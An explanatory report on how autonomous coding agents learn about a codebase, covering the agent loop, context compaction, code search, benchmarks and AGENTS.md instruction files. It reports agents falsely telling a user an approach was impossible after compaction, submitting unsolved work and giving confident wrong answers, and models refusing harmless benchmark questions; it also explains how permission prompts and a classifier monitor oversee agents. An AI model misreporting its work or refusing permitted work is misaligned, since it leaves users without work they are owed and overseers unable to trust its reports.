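# How autonomous coding agents learn about a project, and what they lack when they work without check-ins

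## What is a coding agent, and what does it know when it starts?

A coding agent is an AI system that does programming work on a software project. It takes a request in ordinary language, reads and edits the project's files, runs the software, looks at the result, and continues until it judges the job finished. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity*, define an agent as a language model that runs in a loop to fulfil a goal and has tools for acting on its surroundings. These tools let an agent find the text it needs, unlike the coding assistants of the early 2020s, which suggested the next lines while a programmer typed and saw only the text the editor picked for them. Agents became an established product in 2025, and Robbes and colleagues estimate that 15 to 20% of projects on GitHub, the most common site for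 hosting code, had adopted them to some extent.

A developer can give a coding agent a whole task and leave it to work alone. The agent then makes the small choices within the task, and many of these depend on knowing things about the project, such as which code is safe to build on, who relies on that code, and what someone else is halfway through changing. The agent can look up only some of this.

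### The agent loop

An agent has two parts. The language model takes in text and produces text; it cannot open a file or run a program. The harness, an ordinary program around the model, does those things for it and determines what text the model sees. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how the two work together in Codex, the agent made by the AI company OpenAI:

1. The harness assembles a prompt, which contains the user's request and a good deal of other text, and sends it to the model.
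2. The model replies with either a message for the user or a tool call, which is a structured request such as "list the files in this folder".
3. If the reply is a tool call, the harness carries it out and adds the output to the end of the prompt. Some settings make it ask the user's permission first.
4. The harness sends the longer prompt back to the model, and the cycle repeats until the model replies with a message and no tool call.

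Anthropic's *Explore the context window*, a guide to the company's agent Claude Code, follows one bug fix through this cycle. Users of a website get an "unauthorised" error just after the site renews their login, and a developer asks the agent to fix it. The agent opens the main login file. That file refers to a second one, which handles login credentials, so the agent opens that too. It then opens a third file, which login requests pass through, and the existing tests, which are small programs that run parts of the software and compare the results with the expected ones. It also searches the whole project for the name of the renewal function. From this, it finds that the code cancels the old credential too early. The agent changes the order of the steps, adds a test that will fail if the bug comes back, runs the tests and reports that they pass.

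Everything the agent learns during a task is kept in the prompt. Codex resends the entire conversation with each query, so the agent can use a file it read ten steps ago only because the file's text is still there. Each model has a context window, the maximum amount of text it can handle in one query, including both input and output. A long task with hundreds of tool calls can fill this window, and the harness then compacts the conversation, replacing it with something shorter. Claude Code replaces it with a summary that keeps the user's requests and the important pieces of code, but Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* warns that detailed instructions from early in the conversation may be lost. Delegation also leaves the agent with less detail. An agent can send a subagent, a helper with its own context window, to research a question, but it gets back only the subagent's final report. In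 Anthropic's example, the subagent reads 6,100 tokens of files (tokens are the word fragments that models process) and returns 420 tokens.

The loop ends when the model judges that the task is done, and that judgement can be wrong. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) reports on 1,750 runs by four models. One model submitted work in all of its trials but solved the task in only 44% of them.

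### Repositories, commits and pull requests

Programmers keep a project in a repository, which is a folder of files together with the history of their changes. A program, usually Git, records that history. When a developer commits, Git stores a snapshot of all the files, and anyone with a copy of the repository can go back to it later. Edits made since the last commit are called uncommitted changes, and they exist only in the files on one machine. According to Git's introductory guide, a committed snapshot is very difficult to lose, but uncommitted work can be lost or spoiled.

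A branch is a separate line of commits where someone can work without disturbing everyone else. Each repository has one default branch, which normally holds the version the team shares. To move work from a branch into the shared version, a developer opens a pull request, which GitHub's *About pull requests* defines as a proposal to merge the changes from one branch into another. Colleagues read the changes line by line and comment on them, automated checks run the tests, and if there are no problems, somebody merges the branch. On many projects, the team then deploys the new version, which means installing it on the live ("production") systems that customers use.

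### What the agent has at the start

The harness loads several thousand tokens into the model's context before the user types anything. Anthropic's guide gives representative figures for a Claude Code session with a 200,000-token context window.

| What the model receives | Tokens |
|---|---|
| System prompt: the maker's general instructions on behaviour, tools and the form of answers | 4,200 |
| The project's instruction file | 1,800 |
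| Notes that the agent saved in earlier sessions | 680 |
| One-line descriptions of skills, which are ready-made instructions for particular jobs | 450 |
| The user's personal instruction file | 320 |
| Facts about the machine, such as the operating system and the current folder | 280 |
| Names of connected external tools | 120 |
| The request itself | 45 |

More than half of this is the system prompt, which is the same kind of text for every project. Project knowledge comes mainly from the instruction file (a text file, such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, where a team writes what every agent should know) and the saved notes, which together take up about 2,500 tokens. Both exist only if somebody wrote them or the agent saved them. Without them, the agent starts with the request, a folder path and a short Git report listing the current branch, recent commits and any files with uncommitted changes.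 Codex starts with much the same information. Bolin lists a description of what the agent may do without asking, the user's instructions gathered from several places, and the name of the current folder.

At this point the agent has access to the project's files but has not read them. It can list the file tree, open any file and search all of them for a word. Each of these actions requires a tool call and uses some of the context window.

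A coding agent starts each session with almost nothing from earlier ones. Anthropic states that each Claude Code session begins with a fresh context window, and that only instruction files and the agent's saved notes carry over. The harness loads at most the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of those notes. A developer who explained to an agent on Tuesday why the billing code looks odd will have to explain it again on Wednesday, unless the explanation was saved in the instruction files or notes.

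### What the agent can change

The harm a wrong guess can do depends heavily on what the agent can write to. GitHub's own agent, Copilot cloud agent, can send commits to only one branch, and GitHub requires a human to review and merge the result. The agent cannot approve or merge its own pull request, and the person who requested the work cannot approve it either. A misunderstanding wastes the agent's run and a reviewer's time, but deleting the branch removes the unwanted changes.

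An agent can do more on a developer's own machine, where Claude Code can run any command that the developer could type. By default, Codex can edit files and run commands inside the project's folder, but must ask before it writes elsewhere or uses the network. Both work in the same folder as the developer's uncommitted changes. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* advises developers to have no uncommitted changes before they delegate, so that the agent's edits are easier to isolate and reverse. Claude Code also copies each file before editing it, so that the user can undo its edits. Those copies don't protect against every command, such as `git reset --hard`, which can discard a day of uncommitted work.

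Merging puts the agent's changes into the version that everyone else builds on. Products set different limits on this. In Claude Code's "auto mode", a second model, the classifier, takes the user's place in reviewing the agent's actions. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the classifier by default blocks the agent from merging a pull request that no human has approved, but allows it to push commits straight to the default branch. If the project hasn't set up its own protection for that branch, such a push also puts unreviewed work into the shared version.

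Agents with the widest access can reach live systems and data, such as the servers customers are using and the database that holds their orders. Git cannot restore a deleted customer record, and Claude Code's rewinding does not cover databases or deployments. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a scale of harm from 0 to 10, on which overwriting a scratch file in the local workspace scores 0 and deleting rows from a production database scores 7. Auto mode blocks production deployments by default.

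### Check-ins, and working without them

A check-in is any point during the work at which a person can answer, approve, correct or stop the agent. The agent may ask a question, or the harness may show a permission prompt asking for approval of one action, such as running a command. In a plan approval, the agent describes what it intends to do and waits for approval before changing anything. A person who is watching can also step in without being asked. For example, a Claude Code user can halt the agent with a keystroke, or type a correction that the agent reads once its current tool calls finish. Reviewing a finished pull request is not a check-in, because the agent has already made its choices.

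Current products let agents work with few or no check-ins. Cursor's *Background agents* describes agents that run for minutes or hours on a machine in the cloud, while the user's laptop is closed, and open a pull request at the end. Cursor's *Cloud agents* can also start without a typed request, on a schedule or in response to an event such as an alert from a monitoring service. The self-driving vehicle company Nuro has research agents that work overnight and return finished pull requests by morning. Permission prompts may be off even when a developer is at the keyboard. In figures that Anthropic published in August 2026, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips these prompts. Codex has a setting that does the same.

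Auto mode, now the normal starting mode for interactive Claude Code sessions, sits somewhere in between. The classifier looks for actions that destroy things, send data outside or go beyond the request. This is a safeguard, but it replaces only part of what a person could contribute at a check-in. When Claude Code calls the classifier itself, the classifier works from the user's messages, the agent's commands and edits, and the instruction file. If a fact about the team's plans appears in none of these, the classifier lacks it just as the agent does. Auto mode also encourages the agent to continue without asking clarifying questions, which removes one chance for the fact to come up. Even a warning the user did give can be lost. If a user types "don't push", the classifier will block pushes, but it rereads that instruction from the conversation each time, and Anthropic notes that compaction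 can remove it.

### Two facts about one function

Suppose a developer asks an agent to make an online shop accept delivery dates in the European order, day before month. The agent needs to know which function, or piece of code, turns typed text such as "3/4/2027" into a date the program can use. It searches the project, finds a function named `parse_date`, reads it, finds the eleven places that use it and runs its tests. This takes about a minute, and the agent can check its answer by running the code.

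At a meeting on Monday, the team agreed to delete `parse_date` next week and use an outside library instead, but nobody wrote the decision down. The agent extends the function, adds tests for the new format and makes two more parts of the shop depend on it. All the tests pass. Each step is reasonable given what is in the context window, and no search or test run would have revealed the decision. Anyone on the team could have explained it in one sentence if the agent or the harness had given them a chance.

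A more capable model would search faster and write a neater function, but it still wouldn't know about Monday's meeting. The agent could have found the decision if someone had recorded it in a comment above the function or in a task list the agent can read, so what it can learn depends a good deal on how much the team writes down. Jarmak points out that in a large organisation's code neither the agent nor the reviewer inspects the whole system, so a reviewer may not catch the clash either.

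Some evidence suggests that gaps of this kind hold agents back in ordinary use. Robbes and colleagues cite a study by Kumar and colleagues, who watched 19 developers work with Cursor's agent. The main barrier to using it effectively was its lack of tacit knowledge, the things developers know about a project but have not written down. The sample was small, and the developers were at their keyboards and could fill a gap when they noticed one, which is help that an agent running overnight does not have.

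## How does an agent learn what a codebase does?

An agent learns what a codebase does by searching, reading and running the code one step at a time. What it finds has to fit in its context window along with everything else.

### Searching and reading

Most agents start with the command-line tools that programmers use. One command lists the files in a folder, and the agent can learn something from the names alone, since `invoice_test.py` probably holds tests for invoices. Another command, `grep`, searches every file for a piece of text and prints each line that contains it. The agent searches for a likely word, opens the most promising file, and finds the names of other functions and files to look up next. In this process, called agentic search, the agent chooses each search after seeing the results of the last one.

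Text search reads the files as they are at that moment, so its results are current. However, the agent has to guess a word that appears in the code. A search for "refund" finds nothing if the programmers wrote "reversal". And if a project has twelve functions named `save`, `grep` finds every line that mentions the name but doesn't show which function each line calls.

A language server is a program, originally built for code editors, that analyses the code's grammar and can usually work out what each name refers to. An agent can use it to find where a function is defined or which lines call that function. A dependency graph holds similar information for a whole project, with a link from each file or function to the ones it uses. By following the links backwards from a function, the agent can see what a change might break. Some links will be missing, because the function to be called may be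 determined only while the program is running, for example by a name in a settings file.

### Running the code and reading its history

An agent can also run the tests, start the application and send it a request, or add a temporary line that prints a value halfway through a calculation. Running the code settles many questions that are hard to answer by reading, such as which of two settings takes effect when they conflict. But the agent learns only about the cases it tries, and it may not be able to run software that depends on a company's private data or servers.

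The commit history can help an agent understand puzzling lines. Git can show which commit last changed each line, and the agent can then read that commit's message and see what else the commit changed. A good message includes the reason for the change, such as "the bank sometimes sends the same notification twice", but many contain only the word "fix". Some teams also connect the agent to their issue tracker, which may have a longer explanation.

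### Searching by meaning

Some products index the project in advance so that the agent can search it by meaning. The index consists of embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, usually hundreds or thousands, that represents the meaning of a piece of text. It is produced by a neural network trained to give similar lists to texts with similar meanings.

A program can compare two embeddings by treating them as arrows and measuring how closely their directions match. It multiplies the numbers in matching positions, adds up the products, and divides by the product of the arrows' lengths. The result, called cosine similarity, is 1 for arrows with the same direction and 0 for arrows at right angles. Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, and the network gave "check the password" (0.9, 0.1), "log the user in" (0.8, 0.2) and "draw a bar chart" (0.1, 0.9). The first two phrases share only the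 word "the", but their similarity is 0.99. The similarity between the first and the third is 0.22.

To build an index, Cursor splits a project into chunks such as functions and classes, computes an embedding for each chunk, and stores the results in a database. When the agent searches for "where do we handle authentication?", Cursor computes an embedding for the question and returns the chunks with the closest embeddings. In the company's example, the search finds the file `middleware/session.ts`, which never uses the word "authentication".

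*Deep Agentic Search for Repository-Level Code Question Answering* (Rafiei Oskooei, Ilci and colleagues, 2026) describes the weaknesses of this method. Splitting files into chunks can separate a class from its functions. A large project has many similarly worded passages, so a search can return many that look relevant but aren't. If the index has fallen behind the code, the agent may get an outdated answer, and it has no easy way to notice.

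### One bug fix, counted in tokens

The login bug from the previous section shows how much text these steps add. The counts below are representative figures from Anthropic, and the running total adds them up.

| Step | Tokens added | Total so far |
|---|---|---|
| Text loaded at the start, plus the request | 7,895 | 7,895 |
| Read the main login file | 2,400 | 10,295 |
| Read the file that handles login credentials | 1,100 | 11,395 |
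| Read the file that login requests pass through | 1,800 | 13,195 |
| Read the existing tests | 1,600 | 14,795 |
| Project rules that the harness adds when the agent opens certain files | 670 | 15,465 |
| Search the project for the renewal function's name | 600 | 16,065 |
| Explain the cause of the bug | 800 | 16,865 |
| Edit the login file, and receive the automatic formatter's output | 520 | 17,385 |
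| Add a test, and receive the formatter's output | 700 | 18,085 |
| Run the tests | 1,200 | 19,285 |
| Report to the user | 400 | 19,685 |

The agent read four files, or 6,900 tokens, and the whole task took about a tenth of a 200,000-token window. It couldn't have read everything in a large project. SymPy, a mathematics library that Rafiei Oskooei and colleagues used in their tests, has about 861,000 lines of Python. At roughly ten tokens per line, that is more than 8 million tokens, while several of Anthropic's recent models have a window of 1 million.

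Reading more also takes more compute, since the model has to process the earlier text again at every step. *CodeGrep* (2026) reports that a small open model took 23 rounds and 631,000 tokens for each issue it resolved on SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of 500 real issues from Python projects.

### Does an index work better than searching?

Researchers have compared the two methods several times since 2025, with results that seem to conflict.

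The strongest evidence for an index seems to come from an experiment by Rafiei Oskooei and colleagues, who tested four models on 720 questions about 15 Python projects. Each model answered every question twice, once as an agent with an embedding index and once as an agent that sent a subagent to explore the files with `grep` and similar tools. The agents answered 65.2% of the questions correctly with the index and 46.2% with the subagent, and each correct answer cost $0.32 with the index and $0.74 with the subagent. However, the accuracy gap was 50 percentage points for Gemini 3 Flash and only 6 to 11 for the other three models. The projects also didn't change during the test, so the index never went out of date. And because only one design used a subagent, the experiment can't show how much of the difference came from the index and how much from delegating.

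*Embeddings vs. Grep* (Xue, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested search on its own. It used 1,265 descriptions of real code changes in ten Python projects and scored each search method from 0 to 1 on how near the top it ranked the files that developers had edited. On carefully written descriptions, embeddings beat a standard keyword method by 0.121 when the keyword method searched small chunks of each file, as it often did in earlier comparisons. The lead fell to 0.034 when the keyword method searched whole files. On the rougher text of ordinary pull requests, embeddings led by 0.059 to 0.125.

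Small changes in wording could reverse whether keyword search or embeddings ranked the right file higher. One change to pandas, a data analysis library, concerned a function that rejected a kind of input its documentation allowed. Given a clear description of the fault, keyword search ranked the right file first and embeddings ranked it seventh. Given the developer's title for the change, keyword search ranked the file eighth and embeddings ranked it first. The title included the words "DOC" and "docs", which drew keyword search towards documentation files.

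Xue and colleagues then had a language model expand each description with function names and error messages that the code might contain. With these additions, keyword search scored at least as well as embeddings in every group of Python descriptions. An agent does something similar when it comes up with its own search terms, which helps explain why `grep` works well enough for agents. When the researchers changed an agent's search tool but kept the same model, the share of 96 tasks in which it edited exactly the right files changed by only about 0.04. On a set of 30 tasks, that share varied between 0.03 and 0.30 when they changed the model and its set-up.

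*Improving agent with semantic search*, by Heule, Jia and Jain, reports Cursor's own tests of adding an index to an agent that already had `grep`. Accuracy on questions about code rose by 12.5% on average. In live use, the amount of agent-written code that users kept rose by 0.3%, or by 2.6% in projects with at least 1,000 files. Cursor sells this feature, but the small live effect makes the figures more believable, and they fit with Xue and colleagues' finding that combining the two methods beats either one alone. An index seems useful in large projects, especially when a request shares few words with the code, though the choice of model matters more.

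There is less evidence on structural search. In *From Reproduction to Replication* (2025), agents had to fill in missing functions in research code. They passed 41.7% of the time with embeddings, 36.1% when they did their own searching, and 33.3% with a method that followed the code's grammatical structure. Putting all the relevant code into the context window made the results worse.

### What happens as the context window fills

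Models tend to become less accurate as their input gets longer, even when it contains everything they need. Practitioners call this context rot. *Slipstream* (2026) cites measured drops of 13.9% to 85%.

Raju, Ji and colleagues (2026) looked for the effect in programming in *The Limits of Long-Context Reasoning in Automated Bug Fixing*. GPT-5-nano, a small model, resolved 31 of 100 issues from SWE-bench Verified when it worked as an agent, and its runs mostly stayed under 20,000 to 30,000 tokens. The researchers then put all the files that needed editing into one 64,000-token prompt, along with other code, and asked for the fix in a single reply. GPT-5-nano resolved none, and another small model resolved 7%. The two setups differed in more than length, because a model that replies once can't run tests or correct a badly formed edit, and many of the failures were badly formed edits.

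More capable models cope better with frequent compaction. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave agents long jobs, such as rebuilding a program from its documentation, and varied how full the context could get before the harness compacted it. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same whether the limit was 160,000 or 380,000 tokens. On one of the three benchmarks, the older GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.38 at the lowest limit and about 0.60 once the limit reached 260,000, so frequent compaction seems to have hurt it more than long contexts did.

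Coding agents compact their context in different ways. According to *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), several agents, including Aider and Codex, ask a model for a summary once the context reaches a set size. OpenCode first deletes old tool outputs, and Gemini CLI has the model check afterwards whether the summary left out anything critical. After compacting, Claude Code reloads the project's main instruction file and re-reads up to five files the agent worked with, starting with the most recently modified. For any file over 5,000 tokens, the agent gets only the file's location. Claude Code doesn't reload rules for particular folders until the agent opens a matching file again.

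Summarizing is difficult mainly because the model has to do it before anyone knows what the agent will need next. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) adds that each summary builds on the previous one, so a detail dropped from the context does not come back by itself.

Summaries are especially likely to lose instructions about how to work. Salle and colleagues' program-building task had three rules, including a ban on using the internet. On average, 0.92 of the three were missing from the first summary and 1.93 from the tenth, even though the model was explicitly asked to keep constraints. Opus 4.6 lost far fewer than GPT-5.3-Codex. The researchers also examined 44 real sessions in which users had given 269 instructions before a compaction. The summaries left out 6.2% of the instructions about what to build, but 35.9% of those about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone.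 An agent that forgets what it is building can look at the half-finished code, but there may be nothing in the files to remind it of an instruction like "don't touch the billing folder".

Compaction can also make an agent abandon a decision. Woolford and Suzuki (2026), in *Wait...what was I doing?*, studied a session in which an agent had worked out how to do exactly what its user asked, but the harness compacted the conversation before the agent had built anything. The agent then built a workaround and wrongly told the user that the original approach was impossible. When the researchers reran the session from that point without compaction, the agent kept to its plan in all 15 runs. They also compared three compaction methods over 35 runs each. The agent kept to its plan about twice as often with the best method, which the researchers had designed, as with the other two. That method kept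 all of the agent's own messages word for word and removed the tool outputs. This is a single case with a fairly small model, but it shows that an agent can lose track of its plan even when its files are intact.

Salle and colleagues saved the full conversation to a file and told the agent where it was, but scores did not improve. An agent has little reason to look for information it doesn't know is missing.

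A subagent keeps bulky search results out of the main agent's context. In Claude Code, it starts without the conversation so far, so it receives what the user said earlier only if the main agent repeats it in the assignment. The built-in subagents for exploring and planning also skip the project's instruction file.

Information also gets lost when a subagent reports back to the main agent. Rafiei Oskooei and colleagues traced 41.8% of their subagent design's failures to this hand-off, where the subagent returned nothing usable or the main agent failed to use what it got. In 91% of those cases, the main agent still gave a fluent, confident answer. It had not seen the files itself, so it could not easily spot the mistake.

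An agent has to keep written notes to carry work into another session. Claude Code's saved notes include, for example, the commands that build the project and mistakes to avoid. For a job that takes several sessions, the agent can keep a progress file listing what it has finished, what it tried without success and what comes next. An agent can also build up such knowledge by practising in the codebase beforehand, as in a method called PRAXIS.

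Notes omit whatever the agent didn't think to record, and they become wrong when somebody changes the code they describe. Having too many notes can also be a problem. *SWE Context Bench* (2026) tested agents on 376 tasks that were related to earlier ones. The agents did best when given a short summary of the right earlier task. When they had to search their past work for useful material themselves, they often gained little and sometimes did worse than with no history.

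### How well do agents understand code?

The most direct test of what agents learn from a codebase is part of SWE Atlas, a set of benchmarks from Scale AI. Scale Labs' *SWE Atlas* page describes 124 questions about 11 real projects, including a mail server and a tool that finds leaked passwords. About a third of the questions are about how a system's parts work together. Others are about why something seems broken, or what a new team member would want to know. One asks what the mail server does when the server it is sending to never responds: how many times it tries, how long it waits each time, and what it logs.

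The agent can build and run the software, and the questions are meant to require more than reading the code. For each question, experts listed the facts a correct answer must contain, ten to twelve on average, and another model checks the answer against that list. The agent fails if its answer omits any of these facts or if it leaves any changes in the code.

*SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan et al., 2026) reported a top score of 40.8% in May 2026. On the current leaderboard, Claude Opus 5 leads with 63.2%, followed by Fable 5.1 with 60.0% and GPT-6 Astra with 59.1%. Some models scored lower because their security filters made them refuse harmless questions, and refusals count as failures.

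In one question, the agent had to explain why SimpleLogin, a service that hides people's email addresses by forwarding their mail, sometimes sent replies to the wrong user. This happens because two contacts can have the same reply address, and the program then picks whichever it finds first. GPT-5.4 started a database, created two such contacts, sent four test replies and saw one go to the wrong person. It still failed because it never tried a reply that matched no contact. Gemini 3.1 Pro only read the code and did much worse. Among the Claude models of that time, 46% of the missing items came from explaining the code when the question called for running it.

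The same models do far better at changing code than at explaining it. Scale Labs lists Opus 5 at 99.4% on SWE-Bench Pro V2, where the agent completes programming tasks in public projects. Part of the gap comes from the all-or-nothing grading of explanations, since an answer with eleven of twelve facts fails. A correct fix also requires less understanding than a full explanation. The agent in the login example fixed the bug after reading four files, and could have done so without knowing how the rest of the site worked.

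### What the code was meant to do

All these methods give the agent evidence about what the code does. Comments, commit messages and documentation in the same material sometimes explain what the developers intended. Tests also help, since they record what result somebody expected. But programmers often write tests after the code, and such tests may only record what the code did at the time, including its mistakes.

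Agents can find reasons that are on record. In Rafiei Oskooei and colleagues' experiment, questions beginning with "why" were the easiest for both kinds of agent. This is weak evidence of how agents handle undocumented reasons, because a benchmark's writers can include a "why" question only if they could find an answer.

An agent working on SimpleLogin can find out by experiment that the code allows two contacts to share a reply address. The experiment doesn't show whether the developers forgot to forbid this or allowed it for a customer. Forbidding shared addresses is the right fix if they forgot, but if they allowed them on purpose, that change would break something a customer relies on, and the tests might still pass.

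## Do instruction files such as AGENTS.md make agents better at their tasks?

A team can use an instruction file to record what its code doesn't show. If SimpleLogin's developers allowed shared reply addresses on purpose, one line there could stop later agents from forbidding them. But in the experiments published so far, the files teams actually write have made little measurable difference to how many tasks agents complete. They have a clearer effect on how agents work. An outdated line can also lead an agent to write the wrong code.

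### What the files contain

Developers write an instruction file themselves or ask an agent for a first draft. According to *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (2026), the usual command for this is `/init`, which has the agent inspect the repository and write initial guidelines.

*What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026) found AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md files in 26.3% of 22,854 popular GitHub projects. The median project with such files had 818 words of instructions.

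In *Agent READMEs*, Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 2,303 instruction files from 1,925 repositories and sorted the contents of 332 of them by hand into 16 topics. The table gives the share of files that covered each of a selection of these topics.

| Topic | Share of files |
|---|---|
| Testing | 75.9% |
| Implementation details, such as code style | 70.8% |
| Architecture | 68.1% |
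| Development process, such as how to use Git | 65.1% |
| Building and running the software | 63.0% |
| Overview of the system | 59.0% |
| Security | 14.8% |
| Performance | 14.5% |
| Project planning and management | 5.4% |

An agent could work out much of the material near the top of the table by, for example, listing folders or reading build settings. Few files mention the team's plans, which an agent usually can't work out for itself.

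Most instructions also come without a reason. Zarzycki had language models label about 342,000 statements, and they found no reason given for 74.0% of the instructions. The labels are rough, since the models and the human reviewer often disagreed about topics. Without a reason, an agent that reads "don't cache prices" can obey the rule but can't tell whether it also covers discounts.

Instruction files tend to grow. Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues found that 59% to 67% of the files, depending on the agent, had changed in more than one commit. Of 100 later commits they examined by hand, 66 added instructions, 32 corrected existing ones and 19 deleted some.

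### Do agents complete more tasks with a file?

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026), by Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, most of them at ETH Zurich, reports the largest experiment on this question. The researchers tested four agents on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite, a smaller counterpart of SWE-bench Verified. The projects in SWE-bench Lite have no developer-written instruction files, so the researchers built a second set of 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known Python projects that have them.

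Each agent tried each task once with no instruction file and once with a file generated by the command the agent's maker recommends. It also tried each of the 138 new tasks once with the developers' own file. The table shows the pass rates on those 138 tasks.

| Agent and model | No file | Generated file | Developers' file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | 73.2% | 65.2% | 70.3% |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | 65.2% | 68.1% | 68.1% |
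| Codex, GPT-5.1 mini | 54.3% | 50.7% | 55.8% |
| Qwen Code, Qwen3-30B-Coder | 45.7% | 47.1% | 53.6% |
| Average | 59.6% | 57.8% | 62.0% |

The developers' files raised the average by 2.4 percentage points. If the files had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in five (p = 0.21). Generated files lowered the average by about 2 points on these tasks and by 0.5 points on SWE-bench Lite, and both changes could easily be due to chance. But the developers' files beat the generated ones by a statistically significant margin (p = 0.038).

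Some accounts of this study overstate its result. Early press reports relied on the first version of the paper, which was more strongly worded. The current version reports no significant effect on success in either direction. In October 2026, *The Role of Agentic Instruction Categories for Code Generation* (2026) still described the study as showing that the files "generally reduced task success rates".

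Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, also found no effect, using newer models. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.5 worked on up to 17 tasks from three Python projects, in 288 runs total. In each run, the agent had the project's whole instruction file in its prompt, a small wiki about the project that it could consult, or neither. Claude Code passed 53.3% of the time with neither and 55.6% with the file, while Codex passed 58.8% and 56.9% of the time, respectively. The wiki didn't help noticeably.

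Khatri examined the near-misses, where the agent's code failed only one to four tests, and concluded that the agents lacked skill rather than facts about the project. In one task, the software had to renew a login token before it expired, but the agent's code waited for a request to fail and then tried again. Khatri reran two of the near-misses with both agents, and adding the instruction file never turned a failure into a pass.

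Skill and knowledge are harder to separate than this suggests. If a maintainer had written "renew tokens before they expire" in the file, the agent might have chosen the right design. Khatri's result shows that the existing files lacked the line that would have helped, but it leaves open whether a file written to supply such a fact would work.

The experiment was also too small to detect anything but a very large effect. Khatri calculated that it had only a 57% chance of detecting a true improvement of 30 percentage points. Reliably detecting a 10-point improvement would take 120 to 200 tasks. The study therefore only weakly supports what Gloaguen and colleagues found with many more tasks.

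### Do the files save time or money?

In Gloaguen and colleagues' experiment, generated instruction files raised the average cost of the agents' work by 20% on SWE-bench Lite and 23% on the new tasks, and those written by developers raised it by up to 19%. With instruction files, the agents ran more tests, searched more and read more files.

The extra work came from following the instructions. Agents used `uv`, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the instruction file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. It is therefore unlikely that pass rates failed to improve because agents ignored the files.

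In *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files*, Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Codex redo 124 small pull requests from 10 repositories, with and without each project's AGENTS.md. With the file, the median run time fell 28.64%, from 99 seconds to 70, and median output tokens fell 16.58%. Nearly all the tokens in a run are text that the model reads, so the drop in output did not lower the median total, which rose slightly.

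Lulla and colleagues didn't test whether the resulting code worked. They reviewed 50 of the tasks and confirmed that the agent had made a real attempt, but an agent making a real attempt can still finish sooner by checking less. Their tasks were small, with at most 100 changed lines, and they chose projects whose files described both the code's structure and its conventions. Either choice might explain why their result differs from Gloaguen and colleagues'. In Khatri's experiment, Codex took about the same time with and without a file.

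Whether an instruction file adds or saves work probably depends on the instructions in it. "Run all the tests after every change" adds work, but other instructions can save it. One of Khatri's projects, a compiler called opshin, has an AGENTS.md that warns that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. With the file in its prompt, Claude Code ran the full suite an average of 2.44 times per attempt instead of 3.67, and finished in about 34 minutes instead of 45.

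This evidence comes from five tasks and isn't statistically significant. Khatri noticed the pattern only after the fact, and Codex showed no such saving. But the explanation is plausible, because an agent can't tell how long a test suite takes by reading it. Without the line, which is about ten words long, it can only find out by running the tests, which takes 20 minutes each time.

### What the experiments leave out

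The task descriptions in these experiments included much of what a developer would normally leave unsaid. Many of the pull requests Gloaguen and colleagues used for their new tasks had vague descriptions, and some had none, so the researchers had a model write a fuller description of each task from the original text and the finished code change. These descriptions explained the expected behaviour without revealing the solution, and specified any new feature exactly. They make the tasks a fair test of programming skill, but they give an agent far more information than a developer's one-sentence request would.

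When the researchers rewrote the SWE-bench task descriptions in the same way, GPT-5.2's pass rate without an instruction file rose from 57.0% to 70.8%, and Qwen3-30B-Coder's rose from 30.3% to 46.9%. These gains are several times larger than the average effect of the developers' instruction files.

Generated files didn't reliably help with the original SWE-bench descriptions either. But an agent wrote those files from the repository, so they could hardly contain anything the developers had never recorded. Developer-written files might contain facts recorded nowhere else, but the researchers tested these files only with the fuller descriptions.

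The other two studies have a similar limitation. Khatri's prompts were the descriptions of finished pull requests, usually written after the details were settled. Lulla and colleagues had a model write each task description from the finished code change.

Pass rates also don't measure some of the benefits of an instruction file. Suppose the online shop's AGENTS.md had included the line "We are replacing `parse_date` next week, so don't add new uses of it". An agent that read this could have avoided the function, but its pass rate would have been the same, because all the tests passed anyway. Teams write many of their rules for similar reasons, such as keeping the code consistent or saving reviewers work, which tests of the finished feature rarely check.

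The null results therefore apply to the files teams write today, used on well-described tasks in Python, a language models know well. They don't show that missing facts are harmless. In *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*, Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026) withheld facts that a task required, and agents failed the parts that depended on those facts.

### What happens when a file is out of date?

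For 24 days, Codex's own AGENTS.md included an instruction to update a document that the maintainers had already deleted. A more serious mistake occurred in a project described in *Codified Context* (2026), where a document for agents still referred to an old way of storing a game character's abilities. An agent relied on it and built the damage calculations on code that the project had abandoned. The result looked correct, and only testing revealed the mistake.

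The most careful count of such errors is in Ghimire and Damian's *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026). They checked 41,090 mentions of files and folders in instruction files from 3,346 projects and estimate that 2.2% were wrong. Slightly more than half of these had been wrong from the start. When developers moved or deleted something that an instruction file mentioned, 61% of the outdated mentions were gone or correct by the time of the study, mostly because of an edit in the same commit. The rest had been wrong for a median of 59 days.

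Other counts of broken references look worse. *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development* (Treude and Baltes, 2026) found that 23.0% of 356 repositories had references to code that no longer existed, though the affected repositories typically had only one. *Superintelligent Software Engineering* (Gholinejad, 2026) studied 452 of the most popular projects. In the median instruction file that named any paths, 9.5% to 22% of those paths didn't exist, depending on what counted as a path.

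But a missing path isn't always a mistake, since it may be an example or a file that appears only when someone builds the software. Ghimire and Damian checked a sample of their missing paths by hand and found that only 42% were real errors, so their lower estimate is probably closer to the truth for most projects. Instruction files in private projects may be more outdated. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, cite a study of 441 company repositories in which 73.8% of agent configuration files had never changed after their first commit.

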